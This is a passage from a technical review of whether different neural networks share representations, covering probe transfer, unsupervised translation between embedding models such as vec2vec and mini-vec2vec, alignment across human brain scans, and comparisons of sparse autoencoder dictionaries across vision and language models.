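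The special geometry won 50.3 per cent of the comparisons, and a control that applied the same amounts of stretching along random directions won 51.0 per cent. The proposed geometry therefore had no detectable benefit, though this is not direct evidence about transport between models. Murphy and Brostow's stretching may have helped because it came from the spread of the carried vectors themselves.

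The failure led Acharya and colleagues to find that concepts tend to lie in directions along which a model's output vectors vary little. They extracted 27 concept directions, such as male to female, country to capital and English to French, and ordered the axes of each model's space from most to least variance. The axes needed to capture half of an average concept vector's squared length account for 93 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 per cent for a random vector. Subtracting the vectors of paired words could produce this tendency by itself, because it cancels whatever the words have in common, but probes and dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders showed the same tendency in the models where the researchers could test them.

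This does not directly show that centred kernel alignment overlooks concepts, because that score depends on how the inputs vary, whereas Acharya and colleagues measured the variance of output vectors. All eight models tested encode grammar, but not consistently in the same part of the space. Parts of speech were easier to read from the high-variance directions in six of the models and from the low-variance directions in the two Qwen 2.5 models.

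Even a single model may hold several copies of a concept. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four language models sentences containing the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks, such as counting apples, comparing sizes, adding, and naming the next number. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of one task usually explained less than 20 per cent of the variance of another, so the tasks occupy mostly separate parts of the space. Yet linear combinations of the two tasks' vectors correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. When the researchers rotated and scaled one task's arrangement of the nine numbers to best fit another's, the average disparity was 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

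The numbers keep nearly the same order and spacing from task to task, but their location changes. Tasks about odd and even numbers or primes aligned less well, and Hu and colleagues suspect that a linear map isn't enough for them. The result rests on only nine points, and a number line is a simple shape to match. Still, it suggests that a concept may not have a single direction, even within one model. A vector for "three" taken from sentences about counting may not work in addition problems, so a failed transfer between two models could come from a mismatch of tasks.

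### Moving probes to a new model

Developers who use a probe to watch for a property such as negative sentiment face this question whenever a new model replaces the old one. How much work they can save depends on how the two models are related.

Concepts are easiest to carry over when the new model descends from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes from base models in four families and applied them, without any map, to successors made by distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. The probes still transferred even though the concept's direction had turned, because a probe's score depends only on the part of a vector that lies along the probe's direction. If the concept's direction turns by 60 degrees, half of the difference between the classes remains along the old direction, which may be enough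 to tell them apart if they were well separated. This kind of transfer reflects shared ancestry, so it isn't evidence that independent models converge.

Unrelated models need a map, but how to fit it and which layers to match remain open questions. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors and applied it to a second model's vectors after a linear map. The classifier kept most of its accuracy for every pair they tried, but they had fitted the map for that task, an advantage it would lack for a new concept. Matching layers is also difficult, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lets each target layer draw on several source layers at once.

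If the strong form held, developers could fit one rotation on unlabelled texts and use it to transfer every probe and steering vector to another model, including those for concepts nobody had tested. A single linear map that wasn't a rotation would also allow this, but probes and steering vectors would need separate conversion rules, and fitting the map would probably take more paired data. If only the weak form held, developers would need labelled examples and new training for every concept in each new model.

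Current results put independent language models between the first two cases, with enough exceptions that a probe carried to a new model needs checking there. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes would rank a text with the concept above one without it roughly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for the target model's own probes. For a property that occurs in one text in a thousand, that difference could mean many more false alarms. Ranking also doesn't determine the alarm threshold, which has to be set using some labelled examples from the new model.

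## Translating between models without paired examples

The maps in the previous section came from paired data. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a translator, vec2vec, without pairs. They used one model's vectors for a million texts and another model's vectors for a million different texts. Given the first model's vector for a new text, vec2vec could approximate the second model's vector for the same text.

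### What two clouds of points must have in common

Each model's vectors form a cloud of points. A linear map fitted on paired examples can succeed even if all the distances between points differ from one cloud to the other. Without pairs, the clouds must also share enough distinctive shape to show which points correspond. Successful translation without pairs therefore implies that a good map exists, but a good map may exist even when it can't be found without pairs.

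A cloud's average position and spread are not enough to find the map. Suppose both clouds follow normal distributions, so each is a smooth ellipsoid. If the method may use any linear map, it can reshape both ellipsoids into balls, and every rotation of one ball then fits the other equally well. If it may only rotate or reflect, it can match the axes by length, but each axis could still point either way. In 768 dimensions that leaves 2⁷⁶⁸ perfect fits, only one of which places every text correctly. So a method can succeed only if the clouds have clusters or other irregularities that are arranged alike in both models. The rectangle of four words in the earlier example was too symmetrical for such a method to work.

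Researchers had already translated words between languages without a dictionary, but Jha and colleagues note that those methods typically relied on overlapping vocabularies. Their experiment used two disjoint sets of texts, so no point in one cloud has an exact counterpart in the other. But both sets came from Natural Questions, a collection of people's queries and answers from Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one cloud came from novels and the other from legal contracts.

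### How vec2vec works

An input adapter for each model, A₁ or A₂, converts that model's vectors to a common size. A shared core, T, processes the converted vectors from both models. An output adapter, B₁ or B₂, then converts the result into the format of either model. All of these are neural networks, so the translation need not be linear. For a vector u from model 1, the translation into model 2 and the route back into model 1 are

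F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))) and R₁(u) = B₁(T(A₁(u)))

F₂ and R₂ do the same for vectors from model 2. Training adjusts all the parts together to satisfy four demands:

- Translated vectors should look genuine. Separate networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones while the translator learns to fool them. Further discriminators do the same for the vectors that leave the shared core. This is the adversarial loss.
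- A vector that goes through the core and back into its own model's format should come out unchanged, so R₁(u) should equal u. This is reconstruction.
- A vector that goes to the other model and back should also return to where it started, so F₂(F₁(u)) should equal u. This is cycle consistency.
- The inner products among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space. Jha and colleagues call this vector space preservation.

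A translator could satisfy the adversarial loss alone while sending all texts about cooking to the region for law and vice versa, as long as the translated embeddings as a whole had the right distribution. Cycle consistency doesn't rule this out, because F₂ could undo the swap. The requirement to preserve inner products penalises the swap if cooking and law have different relations to other topics. It also builds part of the strong form into the search, since it favours translations that keep similarities intact.

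Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained a translator from GTE to GTR, two text models with different backbones. The full method ranked the right text first 91 per cent of the time. Removing any one of cycle consistency, the constraint on inner products or the discriminators at the core reduced the figure to 0. It also fell to 0 when they kept every part but did not tune the settings, so these failures may be due as much to how delicate the training is as to the loss of the parts themselves.

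Success also depends on the starting values. For two related models, 14 of 15 training runs found at least 80 per cent of the matches within a fixed budget, and the other found 72 per cent. For two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent. The published results come from the best of several runs. Choosing the best run by counting correct matches requires paired examples, even if the training itself doesn't use them.

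### Results on ordinary and unfamiliar texts

The six main encoders were GTR, GTE, Stella, E5, Granite and CLIP, each of which turns a text into one vector. CLIP also handles images and is discussed later. Jha and colleagues tested the other five on 65,536 new texts in batches of 8,192. They translated each text's vector, then ranked the target model's 8,192 vectors for that batch by their cosine with the translated vector. Across the 20 ordered pairs of models, the average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and the correct vector ranked first for 82 to 100 per cent of texts.

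Six of the 20 pairs combine GTE, Stella and E5, whose embeddings hardly need translating, so the other 14 are the real test. Their cosines were 0.74 to 0.87, and the correct vector still ranked first for 82 to 100 per cent of texts. The method also worked between GTE and a version of Qwen about 37 times its size, picking the correct vector from 1,024 candidates 92 per cent of the time in one direction and 88 per cent in the other.

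The translators were trained only on Natural Questions. On 800 tweets, they ranked the correct tweet first in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. On 8,192 medical records, they ranked the correct record first in 1 to 100 per cent of cases, and only GTE and Stella, which were nearly aligned before translation, reached 100 per cent. The 14 pairs of unrelated models scored between 1 and 60 per cent, and half of them scored 12 per cent or lower. These results are far above chance but far short of a translation that works for any text.

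The low figures don't show that the models arrange medical records differently. Without translation, E5's vectors were correctly matched to their counterparts in GTE 98 per cent of the time. Translation lowered that to 60 per cent, so in this case the translator damaged a match that already existed. Medical records are probably also more alike than Wikipedia passages, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

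Jha and colleagues also tested whether concepts survive translation. They matched each translated tweet to the nearest of the target model's vectors for 19 topics. For unrelated models, the match was correct 24 to 37 per cent of the time, about as often as with the target model's own vectors for the tweets (24 to 34 per cent). Translation lost much of the content of the medical records. A correct disease description was among the ten nearest in only 9 to 36 per cent of cases, against 76 to 100 per cent for the target's own vectors.

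Someone who steals a database of such vectors may therefore learn about the private texts behind them, even without the model that produced the vectors.

### A nearly rigid map is enough

Because vec2vec is non-linear, its success doesn't show that the models' distances agree. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced it with a linear map that stays close to a rotation. The procedure has six steps:

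1. Subtract each model's average vector and bring every vector to length one.
2. Group each cloud into 20 clusters and treat their centres as landmarks. The clusters presumably reflect recurring themes.
3. List the cosines between landmarks within each model, then look for the numbering of B's landmarks that makes the two lists agree best. This is a quadratic assignment problem. Twenty landmarks have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ numberings, so a program searches for a good one by repeated improvement.
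4. Describe every text by its cosines with the landmarks. Once the landmarks match, descriptions from the two models are comparable, as in the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the descriptions, so that a few bad matchings do little harm.
5. Pair each of A's vectors with the average of the 50 vectors in B that have the most similar descriptions, and fit a rotation to these makeshift pairs.
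6. Rotate A's vectors, pair them with the average of their 50 nearest neighbours in B, and refit. Repeat this 50 to 100 times, blending the old and new maps equally each time, then make one last correction with 500 clusters.

A blend of two rotations is generally not a rotation itself, so the final map may stretch space a little.

Dar used the same five text encoders and text collection as Jha and colleagues, but only 60,000 texts. He kept 8,192 for testing and divided the rest between the two models without overlap. The correct text ranked first in 96 to 100 per cent of cases for all 20 pairs, and three repetitions gave almost identical results. Each run took under ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec usually took one to seven days on a GPU. Only GTR and GTE caused difficulty, and Dar raised the number of clusters to 30 for that pair. Even the failed runs on it found about 90 per cent of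 the matches.

This replication succeeds, and it also changes what the original result means. Matching texts between these encoders does not require non-linear translation, since a map close to a rotation does as well or better. The search for that map starts from coarse shared structure, consisting of 20 themes and how similar they are to each other. The resulting map also preserves the detail that distinguishes one text from 8,191 others. Koepke and colleagues found no such agreement on fine detail between vision and language models.

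However, the result comes from a narrow range of models. All five encoders are trained to give texts of similar meaning nearby vectors, so their training directly shapes the similarities that the method compares. That fits the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Jha and colleagues, which covers models with the same objective and modality. The result is weaker evidence about the inner layers of language models that learn to predict the next word.

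### What a cosine of 0.8 shows

If two models matched exactly up to rotation and scale, then after centring, the right rotation would give a cosine of 1 for every text. Some of the results from Jha and colleagues show that cosine and matching accuracy are largely unrelated, so a cosine of 0.8 with nearly perfect matching is weak evidence that two models come close to this. The table includes their comparison method, optimal transport, which finds the best overall assignment between two sets of points. It had an easier task, because both sets contained vectors for the same texts.

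| Translation | Method | Average cosine | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% |
| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% |
| GTR to E5 | optimal transport | 0.83 | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTR to E5, medical records | vec2vec | 0.82 | 1% |
| GTE to Qwen, 1,024 candidates | vec2vec | 0.50 | 92% |

A cosine of 0.83 can thus accompany 84 per cent correct matches or none, and a cosine of 0.50 can accompany 92 per cent. The likely reason is the average vector. In these encoders, all vectors lean the same way, and Dar puts the average at roughly 30 to 70 per cent of a vector's length. Let m be that share, and let c be the cosine that remains after one subtracts the average from both vectors. For vectors of length one with the same average,

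cosine = m² + (1 − m²)·c

When m = 0.7, a method that returned the average direction for every query would score 0.7 without identifying anything. A score of 0.80 then corresponds to c = 0.61.

Dar's own cosines, measured after centring, were 0.49 to 0.60 for unrelated models and 0.61 to 0.71 for GTE, Stella and E5. These figures understate the similarity in the original space, as Dar warns, but they better measure how similarly two models represent a particular text, because centring removes the average vector, which is the same for every text. At these values, roughly a quarter to a half of a translated vector's squared length lies along the correct direction.

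Matching can succeed with an imprecise translation because the translated vector only has to be closer to the correct text than to the other candidates. If the 8,191 wrong candidates pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, their highest cosine with the translated vector would be about 0.14. Real texts are less spread out, but a centred cosine of 0.5 with the correct text still leaves a wide margin. Picking one text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information, far less than a list of 768 numbers can hold.

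Near-perfect matching is therefore good evidence that two encoders preserve much of the same information about ordinary texts, and that a nearly rigid map can translate it from one to the other. The cosine similarities are evidence against exact agreement on distances, unless the method missed a much better rotation. Fitting a rotation on true pairs would show how much of the shortfall from perfect similarity comes from the search and how much from differences between the models. A study of human brains includes that comparison.

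### A common space across eight brains

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) applied Dar's method to brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. For this dataset, eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a separate encoder on each person's scans alone. Each encoder turns a scan into a vector and learns to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph.

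They then looked for a rotation from each person's vectors to every other person's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen. The result depends on the starting point, so they computed ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair. They kept the set of candidates that were most consistent with each other, meaning that rotating from one person's vectors to a second's and then to a third's gave nearly the same result as rotating directly from the first to the third. Unlike counting correct matches, this selection method doesn't require paired examples.

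The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used in training. After rotation, one person's vector for a photograph picked out the other person's vector for it 78 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent by chance. The correct photograph had an average rank of 2.7, compared with 258 by chance. When the researchers combined the rotations into a single space for all eight people, the success rate rose to 82 per cent and the average rank improved to 2.1.

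The next table compares this method with other ways of relating two people's scans. The last column gives RSA, computed with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

| Method | Paired photographs in training | Correct photograph ranked first | Agreement on distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | no | 78% | 0.63 |
| Rotation | yes | 88% | 0.63 |
| Ridge regression, a free linear map | yes | 89% | 0.67 |
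| Scans mapped to a vision model's features | no | 48% | 0.73 |
| Scans mapped to a language model's features | no | 35% | 0.76 |

When fitted on pairs, an unconstrained linear map was hardly better than a rotation, so stretching adds little between these brain encoders. The search without pairs scored about ten percentage points lower than a rotation fitted on pairs. The last two rows show a similar pattern to the cosines. Routing the scans through a language model's features gave the highest agreement on distances but the fewest correct matches, perhaps because such features keep the broad content of a photograph and drop the details specific to it.

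Noise may explain much of the gap between an agreement of 0.63 and 1. Two viewings of the same photographs by the same person gave an agreement of only 0.53 on average, although the comparison between people used averages over repeated viewings, which are less noisy. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say that direct tests of distance are still needed to show that the spaces differ only by a rotation. They also acknowledge that all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may account for part of the match.

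A rotation relates one human brain to another much better than it relates a vision model to a brain. A map fitted on paired examples from the vision model DINOv2 to a person's brain vectors found the right photograph 24 per cent of the time if it had to preserve angles, and 51 per cent of the time if it could also stretch the vectors. Human brains share an anatomy and much of their experience, so their similarity is weak evidence about networks that differ in design and training data.

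### Image networks, and pictures against words

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search for the rotation directly, without landmarks. They place both clouds on a sphere and look for the rotation that maximises the average of

exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

over all combinations of a point from A with a point from B, where θ is the angle between the two points. A large σ rewards a rough overlap of the clouds and a small σ rewards close contact between individual points, so the search starts with a large σ and reduces it in stages.

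They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and used the rotation to stitch each pair into one network. On handwritten digits, the stitched network classified 96.6 per cent of images correctly with a rotation found without paired examples, and 96.8 per cent with one fitted on 1,024 paired examples. The figures were 72.8 and 73.5 per cent on small photographs in 10 classes, and 31.2 and 34.5 per cent with 100 classes. Each result without paired examples required 50 restarts, and small changes to the settings sometimes had large effects. The method often still needed some known pairs for more complex vectors, such as those from CLIP or those for English and French words.

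Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that success is more likely when a cloud has less symmetry. They also found that high final scores at a small σ coincided with accurate joined networks, so one can recognise a good rotation without paired examples and restart until one appears. That would remove one weakness of choosing the best of several runs.

Translating between modalities is harder, even with CLIP, which was trained on paired images and captions. When Jha and colleagues translated between CLIP and text-only encoders, the right text ranked first in 0 to 72 per cent of cases. GTE and E5 failed almost completely in both directions, while Stella reached 31 per cent into CLIP and 61 per cent out of it. Yet GTE and E5 are nearly aligned with Stella before any translation, so it seems more likely that training failed than that they lack the necessary structure.

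They also used captions to search for pictures, translating Granite's vector for each caption into CLIP's space and ranking 5,000 images against it. The right image was among the first 16 for 23 per cent of captions, compared with 75 per cent for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3 per cent by chance. Granite had never processed an image, and the translator learned only from text. But CLIP had learned from images paired with captions, so the link between pictures and words still came from paired data. A review, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), describes similar efforts to align speech and text without pairs.

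Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, removed that help by including vision models that had never learned from text, but they made the problem easier by matching whole classes instead of single items. For each class, such as cats or ships, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for several descriptions. They then looked for the pairing of picture averages with text averages that made the distances between classes in the two models agree best.

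Ten classes allow 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough to check them all. Most of the vision models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. DINOv2 did best, matching 80 per cent of classes correctly on one set of photographs and 100 per cent on another, using a different language model for each set. On one ten-class problem, the best possible assignment was right for every class, but two standard search methods stopped at worse assignments and got 34 and 38 per cent right. Matching without pairs can therefore fail because of the search method, even when the two models' representations have similar shapes.

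Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger groups, often accurately for fewer than 40 classes, but accuracy fell as the groups grew. They chose these groups from sets of 100 classes by looking for ones on which the two models already agreed, which requires knowing the correct matches. The results show that such groups exist, but they don't show that an arbitrary list of 40 classes would work. Their solver also becomes too slow for problems much larger than 100 classes.

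In a test without class labels for the pictures, they used a program to sort photographs into ten clusters, then matched the cluster centres to ten words. The best combination of models labelled 51 per cent of the photographs correctly and the worst 27 per cent. The best result is impressive without labelled pictures, though any ordinary classifier would do much better. Each cluster centre is an average, which removes whatever distinguishes one cat from another, so the experiment tests only how the models relate broad classes. Koepke and colleagues also found that vision and language models agree at that level.

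## Whether models share the same individual concepts

A map that carries whole vectors from one model to another doesn't show whether the two models build those vectors from the same parts. Even if two language models match closely up to a rotation, the match doesn't show whether each has a separate part for "is in French". Researchers can use a probe to look for such a part, but only if someone has thought of the concept and labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They break each vector into a few recurring parts, which researchers can compare across models.

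### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's vector h into a code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the code as well as it can:

z = σ(W·h + b) and ĥ = D·z + c

W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of offsets. The function σ sets most of the code z to zero. Each column of D is one dictionary entry, a fixed direction in the model's space. Each number in z is how much of one entry goes into the rebuilt vector ĥ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. Older SAEs keep the code sparse with a penalty on its size, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest numbers in each code.

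Dhimoila and colleagues studied vision models that represent each photograph with 768 numbers. Their dictionaries had 6,144 entries, about 38 of which were active for an average photograph. A picture of a dog on a lawn might activate one entry for dogs, another for grass and others for the light and the camera angle. Researchers work out what an entry stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so its name is always an interpretation.

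A dictionary with eight times as many entries as the vector has numbers can produce the same vector in many ways. Sparsity rules out most of them but may leave more than one. A comparison of two models should therefore start by checking whether separately trained SAEs find the same concepts in a single model.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 entries each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder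 weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

Some of the entries without a partner are easy to interpret. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that description 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was active for fragments of longer words. About 35 per cent of one SAE's entries had no partner in any of eight others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

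Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 runs contained a matching entry, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, for each entry. On average, about 75 per cent did. Roughly half of the entries were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, and a tenth were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. The study used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a test based only on decoder weights, so these figures don't contradict the lower ones.

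Removing stable entries from the codes also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries. Stable entries more often stood for phrases or groups of related meanings.

As a group, the unstable entries from one run occupy nearly the same subspace (a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space) as those from another, although the individual directions differ, so the entries are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial vectors of 32 numbers, built from 100 known features, 20 of them lying in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. So many directions are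 crowded into the plane that each SAE learns a different selection of them. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

This matters for the weak form because a linear probe can read any direction in such a plane, regardless of which directions an SAE learns. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a model even if no dictionary entry reliably represents it.

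As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on vectors from an untrained GPT-2. The share of stable entries fell sharply, yet automatic descriptions of the entries could still score highly. Stability across runs is therefore better evidence that an entry reflects something the model has learned than a plausible description is.

### Matching, crosscoders and universal SAEs

Within one model, the cosine between two dictionary entries is meaningful because both lie in the same space. Two models have no common axes, so researchers must compare entries by the inputs that activate them. They run the same texts or images through both models, record when each entry is active, and pair the entries whose activity matches best. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines how far such dictionaries correspond in language models. Wang and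 colleagues (2025) later identified corresponding entries in language models of different architectures.

SAEs trained separately on the same model can learn different entries, which makes matching them after training unreliable. If SAEs were trained separately on two exact copies of Pythia 160M, 58 per cent of the entries would have no match by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. A low match rate between two different models is therefore weak evidence that their concepts differ, unless one compares it with the rate for two SAEs on the same model.

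Other methods train the dictionaries together, so that each entry is meant to stand for the same concept in every model. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds up the outputs of two models' encoders to form a common code. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's vector from the common code. The universal SAE, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead encodes one model's vector and requires every decoder to rebuild the vector of that decoder's model from this code.

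### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues point out that these methods aim at different properties under the same name, "alignment". Let a and b be the vectors that models A and B produce for the same input. Let E stand for an encoder and D for a decoder, with the model's letter attached. The two properties are:

- Translation: D_B(E_A(a)) = b. Encoding A's vector and decoding it with B's dictionary gives B's vector.
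- Concept consistency: E_A(a) = E_B(b). The same entries are active, to the same degree, in both models.

If the codes are equal and B's SAE reconstructs b perfectly, then decoding A's code with B's decoder gives b. So in the ideal case, concept consistency implies translation. The reverse holds only if B's decoder never produces the same vector from two different codes, but it can easily do this when its dictionary has more entries than dimensions.

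Suppose "dog" is at entry 5 in A's SAE and at entry 9 in B's. To translate from A to B, B's dictionary only needs a second copy of its dog direction at entry 5. To translate from B to A, A's dictionary only needs a second copy of its own dog direction at entry 9. Dog pictures then translate perfectly in both directions, but they activate entry 5 in A and entry 9 in B, so consistency fails completely. Training for translation alone can get stuck in this arrangement, because moving "dog" to a common entry would first make reconstruction or translation worse.

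Consistency can also occur without translation, since real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly and their codes agree only roughly. For example, both models may have a dog entry that is active for the same pictures, but B's vector may also contain a lot of information about camera angles that A's vector lacks. Decoding A's code then recovers only the dog part of B's vector.

The difference comes from the large, sparse dictionary. Dhimoila and colleagues prove that for purely linear encoders and decoders, suitably normalised, both goals give the same encoders as canonical correlation analysis.

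### A test with known factors

Because nobody knows the true list of concepts in real models, Dhimoila and colleagues generated artificial data in which two "views" stand in for two models. Each vector has 64 numbers and is the sum of four active factors, chosen from 32, plus a little noise. In the main case, eight of the 32 factors are common to both views and 24 are private to each. Every SAE had 56 entries, and a factor counted as recovered if its strength correlated at 0.8 or more with at least one entry. The results are averages over five repetitions.

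| Training | Shared factors at the same entry in both views | Private factors recovered | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each SAE separately | 2.5% | 100% | 99.4% |
| For consistency, with pairs | 10.0% | 100% | 99.4% |
| For translation, with pairs | 97.5% | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| Matching distributions, without pairs | 5.0% | 100% | 95.4% |
| All of these goals together | 97.5% | 98.8% | 80.9% |

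The 2.5 per cent for separate training is one factor in 40, about what chance would give with 56 entries. It reflects arbitrary numbering and doesn't mean that the SAEs found different concepts. Training for translation fixed the numbering almost completely and kept nearly all the private factors, but it made reconstruction considerably worse.

In a further case, where the views had no factors in common, a permutation test found no shared entries after training with pairs, whether for translation or for consistency. This suggests that training two dictionaries to agree does not by itself create agreement where there is none.

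Unlike in the dog example, training for translation also produced consistency here, probably because of the dictionary's size. Its 56 entries are exactly enough for eight shared factors and two sets of 24 private ones, whereas storing every shared factor twice would take 64. Dictionaries for real models have thousands of entries and plenty of room for duplicates.

### Three vision models and two language models

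Dhimoila and colleagues then used 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to train SAEs on three vision models: ViT, which learned from labelled photographs; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images. They also trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Their scores measure whether something learned with one model's dictionary works on another model. Three of the measures exist in two versions:

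- Sparse probing. They train a classifier on model A that may use only a few dictionary entries, then apply the same entries and weights to model B.
- Unlearning. They find the entries that A uses to recognise attributes of faces and switch off the same entries in B. The score is high if B loses the attributes but can still classify ordinary photographs.
- Targeted perturbation. This is the same test with ten ImageNet classes to lose and the other classes to keep.

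The classifier takes B's codes as input for the consistency score and B's vectors for the translation score, where it uses B's version of the chosen dictionary entries. The translation score also averages in two other measures: the share of variance that the translated vectors explain, and how much of B's performance remains when translated vectors replace B's own. The last measure is about 0.7 even for SAEs trained separately, so it adds about 0.14 to every translation score for vision models.

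| Training | Vision: translation | Vision: consistency | Language: translation | Language: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each SAE separately | 0.137 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| For translation, with pairs | 0.728 | 0.217 | 0.661 | 0.309 |
| For consistency, with pairs | 0.140 | 0.602 | 0.232 | 0.671 |
| For both, with pairs | 0.733 | 0.619 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| Matching both distributions, without pairs | 0.143 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.000 |
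| Matching distributions, plus one pair in 100 | 0.732 | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.744 |

Each kind of paired training mainly achieved its own goal. In the vision models, translation was no better after training for consistency than after separate training, and the translated vectors explained none of the variance. The 0.602 for consistency in that row should be treated with caution, because the paper's appendix reports a score of zero for sparse probes on the same SAEs' codes within a single model, and a probe that fails on its own model should not work on another.

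The zeros for separate training have the same cause as the 2.5 per cent in the artificial data. The scores compare entries that have the same number, such as entry 17 with entry 17, but nobody had matched the entries first.

Training with one pair in 100, about 12,000 photographs, gave better consistency than full pairing. Full paired training may make the codes themselves less useful. Within a single vision model, sparse probes on the codes reached 32 per cent accuracy after full paired training for both goals, compared with 75 per cent after training with one pair in 100. Between the image and text halves of CLIP, the best scores were lower, at 0.505 for translation and 0.554 for consistency.

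The mixed method also compares well with earlier ones. A universal SAE scored 0.731 on translation but 0.435 on consistency. A crosscoder scored 0.596 on translation and 0.794 on consistency when it formed its common code from both models' vectors. When it used only one model's encoder at a time, those scores fell to 0.319 and 0.000. A crosscoder's common code can score high on consistency even though neither encoder could produce it alone.

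These results show that one dictionary can describe several models at once, but not that each model would have yielded that dictionary by itself. For the vision models, the shared dictionary explained 67 per cent of the variance within each model, compared with 84 per cent for separate SAEs. For the language models, it explained more than the separate SAEs did, 71 per cent compared with 62. Separate SAEs are trained only for reconstruction, so this suggests that they had not reached their best possible performance.

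The group also checked the scores against human judgement. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial they saw the photographs that most strongly activated one entry in one vision model. They then chose which of two other sets was more similar, one from the same-numbered entry in another model and one from a random entry. For SAEs trained separately, they chose the same-numbered entry 51.7 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For jointly trained SAEs, they chose it 58.6 per cent of the time when the entry's probe transferred badly and 66.5 per cent when it transferred well. People therefore recognised matches more often when the scores were higher, but they still chose the random entry about a third of the time when the probe transferred well.

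### Why matching without pairs failed here

Without pairs, matching the distributions of vectors and codes did not improve on separate training for the vision models. Dhimoila and colleagues also tested cycle consistency, one of the constraints vec2vec needs, as the only link between the SAEs, and it scored 0.072 on translation and 0.000 on consistency. Yet vec2vec and Dar's nearly rigid map had matched texts between encoders almost perfectly without pairs.

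Each model's cloud contained vectors for the same photographs, whereas Jha and colleagues and Dar used separate sets of texts, so in this respect the photographs did not make the task harder. The three vision models differ more from one another than the five text encoders do, because only the text encoders had similar training objectives.

The method probably matters at least as much. Dhimoila and colleagues match the vectors by projecting both clouds onto random lines and comparing the results, and they match the codes by comparing one entry at a time. If "dog" and "car" are active equally often and equally strongly, comparing the codes this way cannot detect a swap between them. Vec2vec and Dar's method also used the similarities between points within each cloud. The SAE training did not, so its failure doesn't show that the vision models' clouds lack the necessary shape. Running Dar's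 procedure on the same three models would test that more directly.

One result suggests partial success. When only the distributions of vectors had to match, a probe transferred from one vision model to another classified 30 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes, even though the translated vectors explained none of the variance. This gain disappeared when the codes' distributions also had to match.

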